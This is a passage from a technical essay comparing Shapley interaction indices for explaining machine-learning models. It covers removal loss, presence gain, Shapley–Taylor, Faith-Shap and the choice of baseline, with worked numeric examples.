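Checking these sums can catch some common mistakes. Suppose an analyst rescales the weights of the full game and gets 23.33 for $\phi_2(-1)$ instead of 25. The removal loss for features 1 and 2 would then be 15, and feature 2's losses would add up to 23.33 instead of 21.67. A correct total is weaker evidence that the scores are right, since errors in two scores can cancel.

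The last formula also takes the part of a feature's Shapley value beyond what the feature adds alone and divides it among the other features. Feature 3 adds nothing alone, so its whole value of 8.33 consists of presence gains of 1.67 with feature 1 and 6.67 with feature 2.

### Why the scores have no direction

By Myerson's balanced contributions property, the removal loss is the same whichever of the two features is removed. Removing either one eliminates the dividends of every group that contains both, and the two features had equal shares of each of those dividends.

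Manuel, Gonzalez-Aranguena and van den Brink (2012), in *Players Indifferent to Cooperate and Characterizations of the Shapley Value*, consider what happens if the two players stay in the game but become enemies and refuse to cooperate. Every dividend that needs both of them disappears, and the remaining worths are

$$v_{ij}(S)=v(S\setminus\{i\})+v(S\setminus\{j\})-v(S\setminus\{i,j\}).$$

If features 1 and 2 are treated as enemies, the worth of the full set falls from 70 to 40. The new Shapley values are 10, 25 and 5, so features 1 and 2 again lose 13.33 each, and feature 3 loses its 3.33 share of the three-way dividend. The removal loss is therefore also the part of each feature's Shapley value that comes from its cooperation with the other.

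The index and the presence gain are also symmetric in $i$ and $j$, because swapping the two features doesn't change $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ and the weights depend only on the size of $S$. The same is true of any other score that sums second differences with weights of this kind, so none of these scores can show that one feature modifies the other and not the reverse.

To get two different numbers for a pair, an analyst has to go back to the marginal contributions. One option is to divide each feature's Shapley value according to whether the partner has already arrived. Of feature 1's 23.33, 18.33 comes from orders in which feature 2 arrives earlier. Of feature 2's 38.33, 26.67 comes from orders in which feature 1 arrives earlier. It would be a mistake to conclude that feature 2 benefits more from feature 1 than the other way round. In dividends, the part of $\phi_i(N)$ that $i$ earns after $j$'s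 arrival is

$$L_{ij}+\sum_{T\ni i,\;j\notin T}\frac{a(T)}{t+1}.$$

The first term is the symmetric removal loss, 13.33 for both features. The second term is 5 for feature 1 and 13.33 for feature 2, and it comes entirely from groups that exclude the partner. The asymmetry reflects how much each feature produces without the other.

Another option is to divide the loss by the feature's own value. Feature 1 loses 57 per cent of its value when feature 2 leaves, and feature 2 loses 35 per cent when feature 1 leaves. In the glove market, the owner of a right glove and the owner of the left glove each lose 0.167 when the other leaves, which is all of the right-glove owner's value but only a quarter of the left-glove owner's. These ratios measure dependence, in the sense of the share of its value that one player loses when another leaves. They become unstable when a feature's value is close to zero,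 and they don't identify a mechanism by which one feature acts on the other.

### The axioms behind the index

Grabisch and Roubens derived the Shapley interaction index from axioms, as Shapley had derived his value. They believed that nobody in cooperative game theory had measured interaction before. In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal traced the pairwise index back to Owen, who proposed it in 1972. Murofushi and Soneda unknowingly repeated his work some twenty years later.

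Three of the axioms adapt Shapley's own. Linearity is the same axiom, applied to interaction scores instead of values. The dummy axiom requires that a player who adds the same amount to every coalition has no interaction with any other player. Symmetry requires that renaming the players doesn't change the scores.

Each axiom narrows the possible formulas. By linearity, a pair's score is a weighted sum of the worths $v(S)$. To apply the dummy axiom, Grabisch and Roubens take a game whose only nonzero dividend belongs to a group without player $i$. Player $i$ is a dummy in that game, so its score with $j$ must be zero. Repeating this for every such group, they show that the coefficients of $v(S)$ and $v(S\cup\{i\})$ must cancel, and likewise for $j$, so the score must be a weighted sum of second differences. By symmetry, the weight of each second difference depends only on the number of other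 players present.

The index, the loss and the gain all satisfy these conditions, so the choice between them needs a further axiom. Grabisch and Roubens offer two versions of a recursive axiom, which defines the interaction in a group through values in smaller games. For a pair, the first version compares the merged player with its two members, each in the absence of the other:

$$I_{ij}=\phi_{[ij]}-\phi_i(-j)-\phi_j(-i).$$

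For features 1 and 2, this is 60 − 10 − 25 = 25. The second version subtracts $i$'s value with $j$ absent from its value with $j$ present, which gives 35 − 10 = 25.

Both versions extend to larger groups. Under the second, the interaction of three players is the interaction of two of them when the third is present, minus their interaction when the third is absent. Features 1 and 2 have an index of 30 with feature 3 present and 20 with it absent, so the three-way score is 10. The first version starts from the value of all three features merged, 70, and subtracts the score of every smaller group within the three, each measured with the remaining members absent. The single features score 10, 20 and 0, and the pairs score 20, 0 and 10, leaving 10 again. Grabisch and Roubens prove that the two versions are equivalent, given the first three axioms. They also prove that only one index satisfies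 all these axioms and equals the Shapley value for single players. If single players receive the Banzhaf value instead, the same axioms lead to the unweighted average of all second differences.

This uniqueness theorem is less informative for pairs than it looks, because the second recursive axiom, applied to a pair, is the definition of $I_{ij}$. Fujimoto and colleagues call the recursive axiom "tailor-made" and note that once it is in place, the other axioms matter only for fixing the values of single players. Tsai and colleagues find it less natural than Shapley's original axioms.

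Fujimoto and colleagues found a replacement axiom that doesn't use conditional values. It concerns partnerships, which are groups whose members have no effect on any coalition until all of them have joined. Such a group behaves like a single player, so its interaction score should equal the value of the merged player. Suppose the only dividends in a game are $a(12)=20$ and $a(123)=10$. Features 1 and 2 are then partners, and merging them gives a player with a value of 20 + 10/2 = 25. The Shapley interaction index is the only index that satisfies both this axiom and the other standard ones.

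One could instead require a partnership's interaction to be a fixed multiple of any one member's value. In the same game, each partner has a value of 20/2 + 10/3 = 13.33, and the multiple for a pair has to be 2, so the interaction is 26.67. This requirement leads to the chaining interaction index, which Marichal and Roubens proposed. For pairs, it is exactly twice the removal loss. The axioms thus support more than one choice, depending on what a user expects of two features that work only as a unit.

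### Scores that add up to the output

Neither the Shapley interaction index nor the chaining index divides the output among the features and pairs. In the running example, the three Shapley values sum to the full output of 70, and the indices of the three pairs add another 45. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, regard this as a serious fault and replace the recursive axiom with efficiency, which requires the scores of all features and pairs to sum to $v(N)$.

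Efficiency alone doesn't determine the scores, so the Shapley–Taylor definition adds an axiom about pure interactions. If a game's only dividend belongs to a group of two or more features, no single feature gets any of it. When pairs are the largest groups scored, the pairs inside $T$ share all of $a(T)$ equally. There are $t(t-1)/2$ such pairs, so each receives $2a(T)/(t(t-1))$, which is twice its share in the presence gain. The Shapley–Taylor score of a pair is therefore $2G_{ij}$, and the term for a single feature is $v(\{i\})$. In the running example, the single features score 10, 20 and 0, and the pairs score 23.33, 3.33 and 13.33, for a total of 70.

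The name comes from an analogy with Taylor series, which approximate a function from its derivatives at a starting point. The single-feature terms correspond to first derivatives at the empty coalition, and the pair terms correspond to the remainder, which includes all higher-order terms.

Dhamdhere and colleagues support their case with the model $x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$, where each pair has a Shapley interaction index of $c/2$. The three indices sum to $1.5c$, although the model's only interaction term has coefficient $c$. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair $c/3$, for a total of $c$. For a product of $n$ features that equals 1, the pairwise Shapley interaction indices sum to $n/2$. The excess therefore grows with the number of features, so no single correction factor works for every model.

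This is a good objection if the scores are meant to be portions of the output. If they are meant to measure how much feature 2's presence changes feature 1's contribution, they need not sum to any particular value. In the example, feature 2 raises feature 1's contribution by $c$ when feature 3 is present and by nothing when feature 3 is absent, and $c/2$ is the plain average of the two.

They also test the index on a classifier that scores film reviews for sentiment. In the sentence "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures the negation amounts to 0.778 of the total change in the output. Such a share is easy to interpret because all the scores have a common total.

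The drawback is that the single-feature terms contain no information beyond the features' solo effects. Tsai and colleagues object that the Shapley–Taylor index gives too much to the pairs and too little to single features, and that both sets of scores then describe the model badly. Their alternative, Faith-Shap, starts from a property of Shapley values that earlier interaction indices had not used. Suppose we give each feature one number and predict the worth of a coalition by adding up its members' numbers. The Shapley values minimise the weighted sum of squared errors over all coalitions, provided that the predictions for the empty and full coalitions are exact and that a coalition of size $s$ has a weight proportional to

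$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

Faith-Shap uses the same weights but predicts each coalition's worth from scores for both features and pairs. Tsai and colleagues prove that, among indices defined by a least-squares problem of this type, it is the only one that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. Its score for a pair is again a weighted sum of second differences:

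$$6\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{(s+1)!\,(n-s-1)!}{(n+1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

The weights sum to 1, and medium-sized coalitions get the largest total weight. With three features, there are only two coalition sizes, and the pair scores of 25, 5 and 15 match the Shapley interaction index. The single-feature scores are 8.33, 18.33 and −1.67.

The following table compares each coalition's worth with the sum of the scores inside it:

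| Coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 10 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 10 | 20 | 0 | 53.33 | 13.33 | 33.33 | 70 |
| Faith-Shap | 8.33 | 18.33 | −1.67 | 51.67 | 11.67 | 31.67 | 70 |

Neither index can match the worth of every set of features, because neither gives the three-way dividend of 10 a separate score. Shapley–Taylor matches the worth of each single feature exactly but makes the worth of every pair 3.33 too high. Faith-Shap spreads the error, making the worth of each single feature 1.67 too low and that of every pair 1.67 too high.

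Faith-Shap's better fit makes its scores harder to interpret. Adding feature 3 to a coalition never lowers the output, yet the feature's own Faith-Shap score is negative. With more than three features, a pair's Faith-Shap score is also no longer the difference between two conditional Shapley values. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) add in *KernelSHAP-IQ* that the scores depend on the largest group size the analyst allows, so including scores for triples changes the scores of pairs. Including larger groups does not change a pair's Shapley interaction index.

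Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that the pairwise Shapley interaction index solves a weighted least-squares problem. Their approximation starts with the ordinary Shapley values, and the pair scores then refine it. Both this index and Faith-Shap can therefore be said to fit the model well, but only Faith-Shap fits single-feature and pair scores together under the weights above.

### The factor of one half

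An analyst can make the Shapley interaction index efficient without changing the pair scores, by adjusting the single-feature terms instead. Each feature's Shapley value already includes something from its interactions, so half of each pair score comes off the value of each member:

$$\text{main effect of } i=\phi_i(N)-\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}I_{ij}.$$

Fumagalli and colleagues credit Lundberg and colleagues with introducing this correction for pairs in 2020. They credit Bordt and von Luxburg with extending it to larger groups and showing that only these correction factors make the scores add up to the output.

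Software that displays interactions as a table with one row and one column per feature has two cells for each pair. If it splits the score between the two members, each cell contains half of $I_{ij}$, and the main effects go on the diagonal:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 8.33 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 23.33 |
| Feature 2 | 12.5 | 18.33 | 7.5 | 38.33 |
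| Feature 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −1.67 | 8.33 |

Each row adds up to a Shapley value, and the whole table adds up to 70. The index for a pair is double its off-diagonal cell, or the sum of its two cells. The halved index is easy to confuse with the removal loss or the presence gain because the values can be close. For features 1 and 2, they are 12.5, 13.33 and 11.67 respectively. The halved index is the average of the other two, and it equals them only when larger groups don't affect the result.

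The same halving works for the Shapley–Taylor index. Half of a pair's Shapley–Taylor score is its presence gain, and feature 1's gains of 11.67 and 1.67, added to the 10 it produces alone, give its Shapley value of 23.33. Faith-Shap scores also give the Shapley values when each pair's score is split equally between its two features. The same is true of any single and pair scores that are efficient, linear and symmetric and give dummy features zero, because the resulting shares satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms.

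The factor of one half helps predict what happens when a feature is removed. The Shapley values of features 1 and 3 sum to 31.67, but this includes half of each feature's interaction with feature 2. If feature 2 is absent, we must subtract those halves too, which gives 31.67 − 12.5 − 7.5 = 11.67. The true worth of the coalition is 10. The correction therefore reduces the error from 21.67, using Shapley values alone, to 1.67, which is due to the three-way dividend.

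Fumagalli and colleagues use a model of Californian house prices to show how much the main effects can change. For a house in San Francisco, longitude and latitude both have positive Shapley values. After the correction, latitude's positive effect vanishes and the combination of the two coordinates accounts for it. The model predicts a higher price for the house's location, which neither coordinate identifies alone.

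### How the choice can reverse the sign

When every second difference of a pair is positive or zero, every score built from them with non-negative weights is too. Fujimoto and colleagues make this one of their axioms. Two such scores can have opposite signs only if the pair interacts positively in some coalitions and negatively in others.

The smallest example has three features, with $v(12)=1$, $v(123)=-1$ and every other worth zero. The second difference for features 1 and 2 is 1 when feature 3 is absent and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index weights these two values equally, so it is 0. The removal loss gives twice as much weight to the value with feature 3 present, so it is 1/6 − 2/6 = −1/6. The presence gain reverses these weights, giving 2/6 − 1/6 = +1/6.

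The same second differences can occur without a negative output, as in an ordinary majority vote. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. Without the third feature, the output is 1 only if both of the first two are present, whereas with it, either one is enough. Every pair therefore has an index of 0, a removal loss of −1/6 and a presence gain of +1/6.

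The cancellation also occurs with more than three features. In a majority vote among $n$ features, a pair's second difference is 1 when the other features are two votes short, −1 when they are one vote short and 0 otherwise. The index gives every coalition size the same total weight, so the positive and negative terms cancel. Dhamdhere and colleagues use majority votes as evidence against the index, because it gives every pair a score of zero, as if there were no interaction, when the function is all interaction. The Shapley–Taylor index gives every pair a positive score of $2/(n(n-1))$.

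The positive Shapley–Taylor score is more informative than zero, but it captures only part of the relationship. The features complement one another below the threshold and duplicate one another above it. The score is positive because it gives more weight to small coalitions, where the features complement one another. Twice the removal loss is an equally legitimate average, but it is negative because it gives more weight to large coalitions, where the features duplicate one another.

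Tsai and colleagues use a gradual version of the same conflict to argue for Faith-Shap. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds one unit of output, and each pair reduces the output by $p$ through lack of cooperation, so a team of $s\geq 2$ people produces $s-p\,s(s-1)/2$. They expect a sensible pair score to be close to $-p$. With $p=0.1$, Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and the Shapley–Taylor score is positive.

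The disagreement comes from the smallest teams. Two people alone have a second difference of 1.9, because neither can produce anything without the other. With one colleague present it is −1.1, and with two or more it is −0.1. The presence gain gives the 1.9 the most weight and comes to +0.05. The removal loss is −0.05, and doubling it gives −0.1, exactly the $-p$ that Tsai and colleagues had in mind.

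Their expectation rests on treating the two-person minimum as a nuisance and the friction between colleagues as the real interaction. Someone deciding whether to start a team could reasonably take the opposite view. The example shows that Faith-Shap is less sensitive than Shapley–Taylor to the smallest coalitions, which is an advantage only if those coalitions don't matter to the user.

### Which difference to use

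The Shapley interaction index is the natural choice for measuring how much the presence of one feature, $j$, changes the contribution of another, $i$. It compares $i$'s Shapley value in two games, one where $j$ is always present and one where $j$ is always absent, and gives each size of background coalition equal total weight.

The removal loss measures how much of feature $i$'s Shapley value in an existing explanation would disappear if $j$ stayed at its baseline. It is also the difference between conditional and unconditional values in the strict sense, and it is the score to report when an experimenter has disabled $j$ and wants to know how that changed $i$'s share. It needs no separate calculation of $\phi_i(+j)$.

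An analyst can use the presence gains to explain where a feature's Shapley value comes from, since they account for everything beyond the feature's solo contribution. Doubling them gives Shapley–Taylor scores, which divide the entire output among features and pairs and keep each single-feature term equal to that feature's solo contribution. Faith-Shap is preferable if the scores need to predict the worth of many coalitions and the single-feature terms don't need to equal the solo contributions.

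If the three differences disagree in sign, a better formula won't settle whether the interaction is positive or negative. The analyst should then report the average second difference separately for each coalition size. For the majority vote of three, this average is +1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present.

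## Choosing the baseline

Since "absent" means "at its baseline", the choice of baselines affects $\phi_i(-j)$, $\phi_i(N)$ and $\phi_i(+j)$, and with them every interaction score.

The product $f(x)=x_1x_2$ is enough to show how much depends on this choice. Let the input be (1, 1) and the baselines $b_1$ and $b_2$. The output is 1 with both features present, $b_2$ with only feature 1, $b_1$ with only feature 2, and $b_1b_2$ with neither. The second difference is therefore

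$$\Delta_{12}(\emptyset)=1-b_2-b_1+b_1b_2=(1-b_1)(1-b_2).$$

| Baseline $(b_1,b_2)$ | $\phi_1(-2)$ | $\phi_1(N)$ | $\phi_1(+2)$ | $\Delta_{12}(\emptyset)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 |

When $b_1=1$, feature 1 has the same value whether it is present or absent, so it is a dummy and cannot interact with any other feature, even though the model multiplies it by feature 2.

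The sign of the interaction depends on the direction in which each feature moves from its baseline to its actual value. With a baseline of (0, 0), both features rise. With a baseline of (2, 0), feature 1 falls from 2 to 1 while feature 2 rises from 0 to 1, and the fall in feature 1 lowers the output only if feature 2 is present. The size of the interaction depends on how far each feature moves. A model term $c\,x_ix_j$ contributes $c(x_i-b_i)(x_j-b_j)$ to the second difference, so halving both distances divides the contribution by four. One pair can therefore score higher than another only because its baselines are further from the input.

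A pair's interaction score also depends on the baselines of the other features. Take $f(x)=x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with $b_1=b_2=0$. The second difference of features 1 and 2 is 1 when feature 3 is present and $b_3$ when it is absent, so their Shapley interaction index is $(1+b_3)/2$. This is 0.5 for $b_3=0$, zero for $b_3=-1$ and negative below that. The removal loss and the presence gain weight the two coalitions unequally, so they change sign at −2 and −0.5 respectively. An analyst interested in a single pair therefore has to choose baselines for all the features in the game. Keeping feature 3 at its actual value of 1 avoids the choice, but the resulting score of 1 applies only when feature 3 equals 1.

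Every value in a comparison needs the same baselines. Suppose an analyst computes $\phi_1(N)$ for the product $x_1x_2$ with both baselines at 0, and then computes $\phi_1(-2)$ with feature 2 at its average of 0.5. Both values are 0.5, so the removal loss appears to be zero. The loss is 0.5 if both baselines are 0 throughout, and 0.25 if feature 2's baseline is 0.5 throughout and feature 1's stays at 0.

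### One reference input

A single reference input is the right baseline for explaining why the model treats one case differently from another. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) uses the example of a loan applicant with no checking account and a poor credit history. The baseline is the application as it stands, and the input to explain is a version in which both features have changed. Part of the improvement in the applicant's score may come from the two changes together. In the simple model $x_1x_2+x_1+x_2+1$, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output from 1 to 4. Each change alone adds 1, and the remaining 1 is the interaction.

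It makes little difference which of the two cases is the baseline. Swapping them changes the sign of every Shapley value but not the Shapley interaction index, because the index gives small and large coalitions equal weight. The removal loss and the presence gain exchange values. In the earlier three-feature example, explaining (0, 0, 0) against a baseline of (1, 1, 1) again gives features 1 and 2 an index of 25, but a removal loss of 11.67 and a presence gain of 13.33.

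Often there is no obvious second case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common substitutes, including a vector of zeros, the population mean, a blurred image and a paraphrase of a sentence. Zero is a convenient default, but its meaning depends on the units. For a temperature in Celsius, zero is the freezing point of water, and after standardisation it is the average temperature in the data. Rescaling a feature can therefore change the interaction score without changing the model's predictions. The population mean doesn't have this problem, but it may not describe any real person. For example, a feature that records whether someone owns a car has a mean between 0 and 1, a value that never appears in the model's training data.

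In a designed experiment, the analyst constructs the inputs and can include a neutral level for some factors. For a deadline or an offer of payment in a prompt, the neutral level is to leave it out. The interaction then measures whether the offer has a different effect when there is a deadline. Other factors have no neutral level. A job application has to be in some language, and an analyst who chooses English as the baseline should describe the result as a comparison with English. Each alternative to English needs its own score, since the interaction with another factor may be positive for French and negative for German.

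### An average over the data

To compare an input with a population, the analyst can draw the values of absent features from a data set. In the interventional game, the draw ignores the features that are present:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big].$$

Here $x_S$ contains the actual values of the present features, and $X$ is a random case from the data. The interventional score is the average of the scores computed with each case in the data as the single reference, because Shapley values and second differences are linear in the worths.

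Averaging can hide an interaction. In the product example, suppose that $b_1$ is 0 or 2 with equal chance and $b_2$ is always 0. The second difference is 1 for half of the references and −1 for the other half, so the interventional score is 0. Feature 1's Shapley value is also 0, because its contributions of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel. An analyst who looked only at the averages would conclude that the model ignores feature 1. Keeping the score for each reference requires no extra model runs and reveals the cancellation, since the average absolute score is 1.

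When several features are absent, their values should come from the same case. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, stress that fixing some inputs leaves the dependence among the remaining inputs intact. For the product of two features at (1, 1), the interventional score is the average of $(1-X_1)(1-X_2)$. If both features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.5. Software that draws each absent feature separately would give 1, the score for uncorrelated features.

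The choice of baseline population partly determines what the interaction measures. A lender could compare a rejected applicant with all applicants or only with successful ones. The interaction can have a different sign in each comparison if the applicant's income is above one group's average and below the other's.

### A draw given the features present

The observational game also averages over data, but it draws the absent features from cases that match the present ones:

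$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big].$$

The observational game assigns to $S$ the model's expected output for someone who knows only the features in $S$. According to Sarpong and Commey, it agrees with the interventional game only when the features are independent. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) treats the single-reference, interventional and observational games as the same decomposition of a model under three choices of distribution.

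With correlated features, the observational game can produce an interaction in a model that has none. Take $f(x)=x_1+x_2$ at (1, 1), where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. Knowing that one feature is 1 raises the expected value of the other from 0 to 0.5. The expected output is therefore 0 with neither feature known, 1.5 with either one known and 2 with both, so the second difference is

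$$2-1.5-1.5+0=-1.$$

The model only adds its inputs, so the interventional score is 0. The conditional score is −1 because the two features share information, and whichever feature is known first contributes it.

A closed form from Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, confirms this result. For $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, with standardised features and correlation $\rho$, feature 1's observational Shapley value is

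$$\phi_1(N)=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2).$$

Without feature 2, the Shapley value of feature 1 is $\phi_1(-2)=\beta_1x_1+\rho\beta_2x_1$. Adding feature 2 changes this value by $-\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1+\beta_1x_2)$, or −0.5 in the example. With two features, this change is always half of the second difference. Its sign depends on the input. At (−1, −1) the second difference is +1, and at (1, −1) it is 0, although the model and the correlation are the same.

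*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) distinguishes synergistic interactions from redundant ones, in which features share information. It classifies an observational interaction by its covariance with the model's output over the whole data set, with a negative covariance indicating redundancy. For the additive model with a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is −1.5, which correctly indicates redundancy. With a correlation of −0.5, the covariance is +0.5, which indicates synergy. This is reasonable as a description of information, because when two features tend to offset each other, each alone is a poor guide to their sum. But it doesn't mean that the model does anything more than add them.

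Correlation can also cancel out a real interaction in the observational score. If the model gains a product term, so that $f(x)=x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, and the correlation stays at 0.5, the output at (1, 1) is 4. The expected output is 2.5 with one feature known and 1 with neither, so the observational score is 4 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 1 = 0, while the interventional score is 3.

A conditional value also means something different in the observational game. In $\phi_1(-2)$, feature 2 is unknown but not fixed. In the additive example, the output rises by 1.5 when feature 1 joins the coalition, and 0.5 of this comes from an expected rise in feature 2. Holding feature 2 fixed while feature 1 changes requires one of the other games.

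In practice, the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution, because data sets rarely contain enough cases that match the present features exactly. One method that Olsen and colleagues tested weights the available cases by their similarity to the input. If the similarity criterion is loose enough to count every case as similar, the method reproduces the interventional game. For the additive model, the estimated interaction would move from −1 towards 0 as the criterion became looser. Olsen and colleagues found in simulations that the most accurate methods assumed a family of distributions that was correct or nearly correct, and they recommend generative models, or regressions similar in form to the model under study, when the distribution is unknown.

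### The dispute over the two games

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional game using a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second. Both features are 0 or 1 and always equal. At (1, 1), the observational game gives the second feature a Shapley value of 0.25, because knowing it reveals the first. It also gives the pair an interaction score of −0.5, although the model uses only the first feature. The interventional game gives 0 for both the second feature's Shapley value and the interaction score.

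The general argument is causal. A person's real attributes may influence one another, but the model's output depends only on the numbers entered. If an analyst overwrites some of those numbers, the others keep the same distribution, however the real attributes are related. The interventional game uses the expected output after such an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$. This requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world.

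Their experiments add less support than the argument does. They used linear models and took each feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. The interventional values came closer to this standard, but the interventional game yields exactly that quantity for any linear model, so the choice of standard determined the result in advance.

Defenders of the observational game criticise the interventional game for combining feature values from different cases. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this "garbage-in-garbage-out", because the model is evaluated on inputs it was not trained to handle. Rozenfeld, who prefers the interventional game, gives a person under 16 with a driving licence as an example of such an input.

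Pair scores are especially prone to this problem. Suppose the input is a 40-year-old with a licence and the reference is a 10-year-old without one. The second difference also needs the model's outputs for a 40-year-old without a licence and a 10-year-old with one. No 10-year-old has a licence, and if the model's output for that combination is 5 points too high, the interaction is 5 points too low. A 30-year-old without a licence would be a better reference because all four combinations would then be possible.

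*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a similar problem with images. If black is the baseline and a classifier tends to label images with many black pixels as dogs, that tendency will affect the explanation for a real picture of a dog.

Frye and colleagues compared interventional and observational Shapley values on generated data for which the correct explanation was known. The data had 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In ordinary cases, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1 per cent that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector separated the two groups perfectly, and a correct explanation of an outlier would give those five features the largest Shapley values. The interventional explanations failed to do this in a quarter of cases at the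 lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest. The observational explanations failed far less often. The detector responds to disagreement between features, and the interventional method creates new disagreements by mixing features from cases with different hidden values.

This is good evidence against the interventional game for models that detect broken correlations. Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data. The interventional Shapley value of sex, averaged over the data, was zero in the new network, while the average observational value was similar in both networks.

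Frye and colleagues conclude that the interventional game can hide a bias. But the interventional value of zero for sex may accurately describe the new network, which could be inferring much the same information from other features. An auditor who asks whether changing the recorded sex would change a prediction needs the interventional value. The observational value is more relevant if the concern is that predictions still differ between men and women.

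The same ambiguity affects interactions. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, either both 0 or both 1 with equal chance, and consider the models

$$f_c(x)=x_1+x_2+c(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

The last term is zero for every real case, so all these models make identical predictions on the data. With a baseline of (0, 0), the second difference at (1, 1) is $-2c$, which can be any number because it depends on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur. The observational score is −1 for every $c$, even when $c=0$ and the model is additive, so it contains no information about how the model combines its inputs.

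Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove that interventional explanations can be unstable in this way. They note that this may be a problem for companies that retrain their models regularly, since two models that fit the data equally well may have very different explanations. They still consider the interventional game appropriate for explaining the model itself. For instance, lenders in the United States must notify rejected applicants, which requires identifying the features that contributed to the decision. They report that others have suggested the observational game for scientific questions about the data.

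Rozenfeld rejects the observational game because it "assumes causation based on correlation". The argument is that, with two features, the game's Shapley values average two causal accounts, one in which feature 1 influences feature 2 and one in which feature 2 influences feature 1. This argument is weak because every two-player Shapley value is an average over the two orders. The average becomes a causal claim only if the reader interprets "known" as "changed". The objection does apply to an analyst who takes the −1 in the additive example as a fact about the model's mechanism.

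Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the goal is to measure how a model combines two features, provided that the mixed inputs are plausible. The observational game is better for finding out whether two features carry the same information about the prediction. If strong correlations make most mixed inputs impossible, the analyst can follow Miroshnikov and colleagues, who merge dependent features into a single player and show that the two games coincide when the groups are independent. However, merging prevents the analyst from measuring interactions within a group.

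### Removing words from a text

With text, an analyst can mask a word, delete it or replace it. Masking puts a special symbol or padding in the word's place, so the other words keep their positions. It works best for models trained with such symbols. Deletion shortens the text and may leave an ungrammatical fragment or a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as when "not" is deleted from "the film was not good".

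The choice of replacement word can change the size of an interaction considerably. Suppose a sentiment model scores "good" at +1, "bad" at −1, "not good" at −1 and "not bad" at +1, and scores both "not" alone and the empty text at 0. If deletion is the baseline for both words, the interaction of "not" and "good" is −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2. If the baseline for "good" is instead replacement with "bad", and "not" is still deleted, the interaction is −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4. The second score measures the effect of negation on the difference between "good" and "bad", which is twice the difference between "good" and no word.

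Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, compared random replacements for absent words, drawn from a data set, with replacements that a language model chose to fit the remaining words. These are text versions of the interventional and observational games, respectively. In one example, a classifier labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. With "plot" and "confusing" absent, the language model produced sentences such as "practice is fun but brief", which had a 0.51 probability of being negative. Restoring "plot" reduced this to 0.03. When the replacements were instead "script" and "vague", restoring "plot" reduced the probability only from 0.82 to 0.71. The apparent contribution of "plot" was therefore −0.48 in the first case and −0.11 in the second, partly because the substitutes had effects of their own.

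Lu compared random replacements with replacements fitted by a language model on five text datasets, measuring how the prediction changed when padding replaced the words with the highest Shapley values. Random replacement did better on two datasets of reviews and one of sentence pairs. Training the language model further on the task's own texts improved the fitted replacements significantly, so some of their weakness came from a poor estimate of the conditional distribution. The test itself uses padding as a baseline, so it may favour explanations that suit padding.

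A smaller comparison, on 83 film reviews and 86 requests to a voice assistant, measured agreement with word rankings made by one human researcher and by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Replacement | Reviews, human | Reviews, GPT-4 | Requests, human | Requests, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.097 | 0.086 | 0.129 | 0.175 |
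| Fitted to the remaining words | 0.115 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.213 |
| Random, reweighted | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.132 | 0.160 |
| Fitted, reweighted | 0.182 | 0.161 | 0.095 | 0.140 |

The differences between random and fitted replacement are too small to favour either. The human and GPT-4 agreed much better with each other, at 0.710 for the reviews and 0.856 for the requests, but their rankings did no better than the Shapley values in the padding test. Agreement with people is therefore a poor way to choose a baseline, since the words people consider important may not be the ones the model uses.

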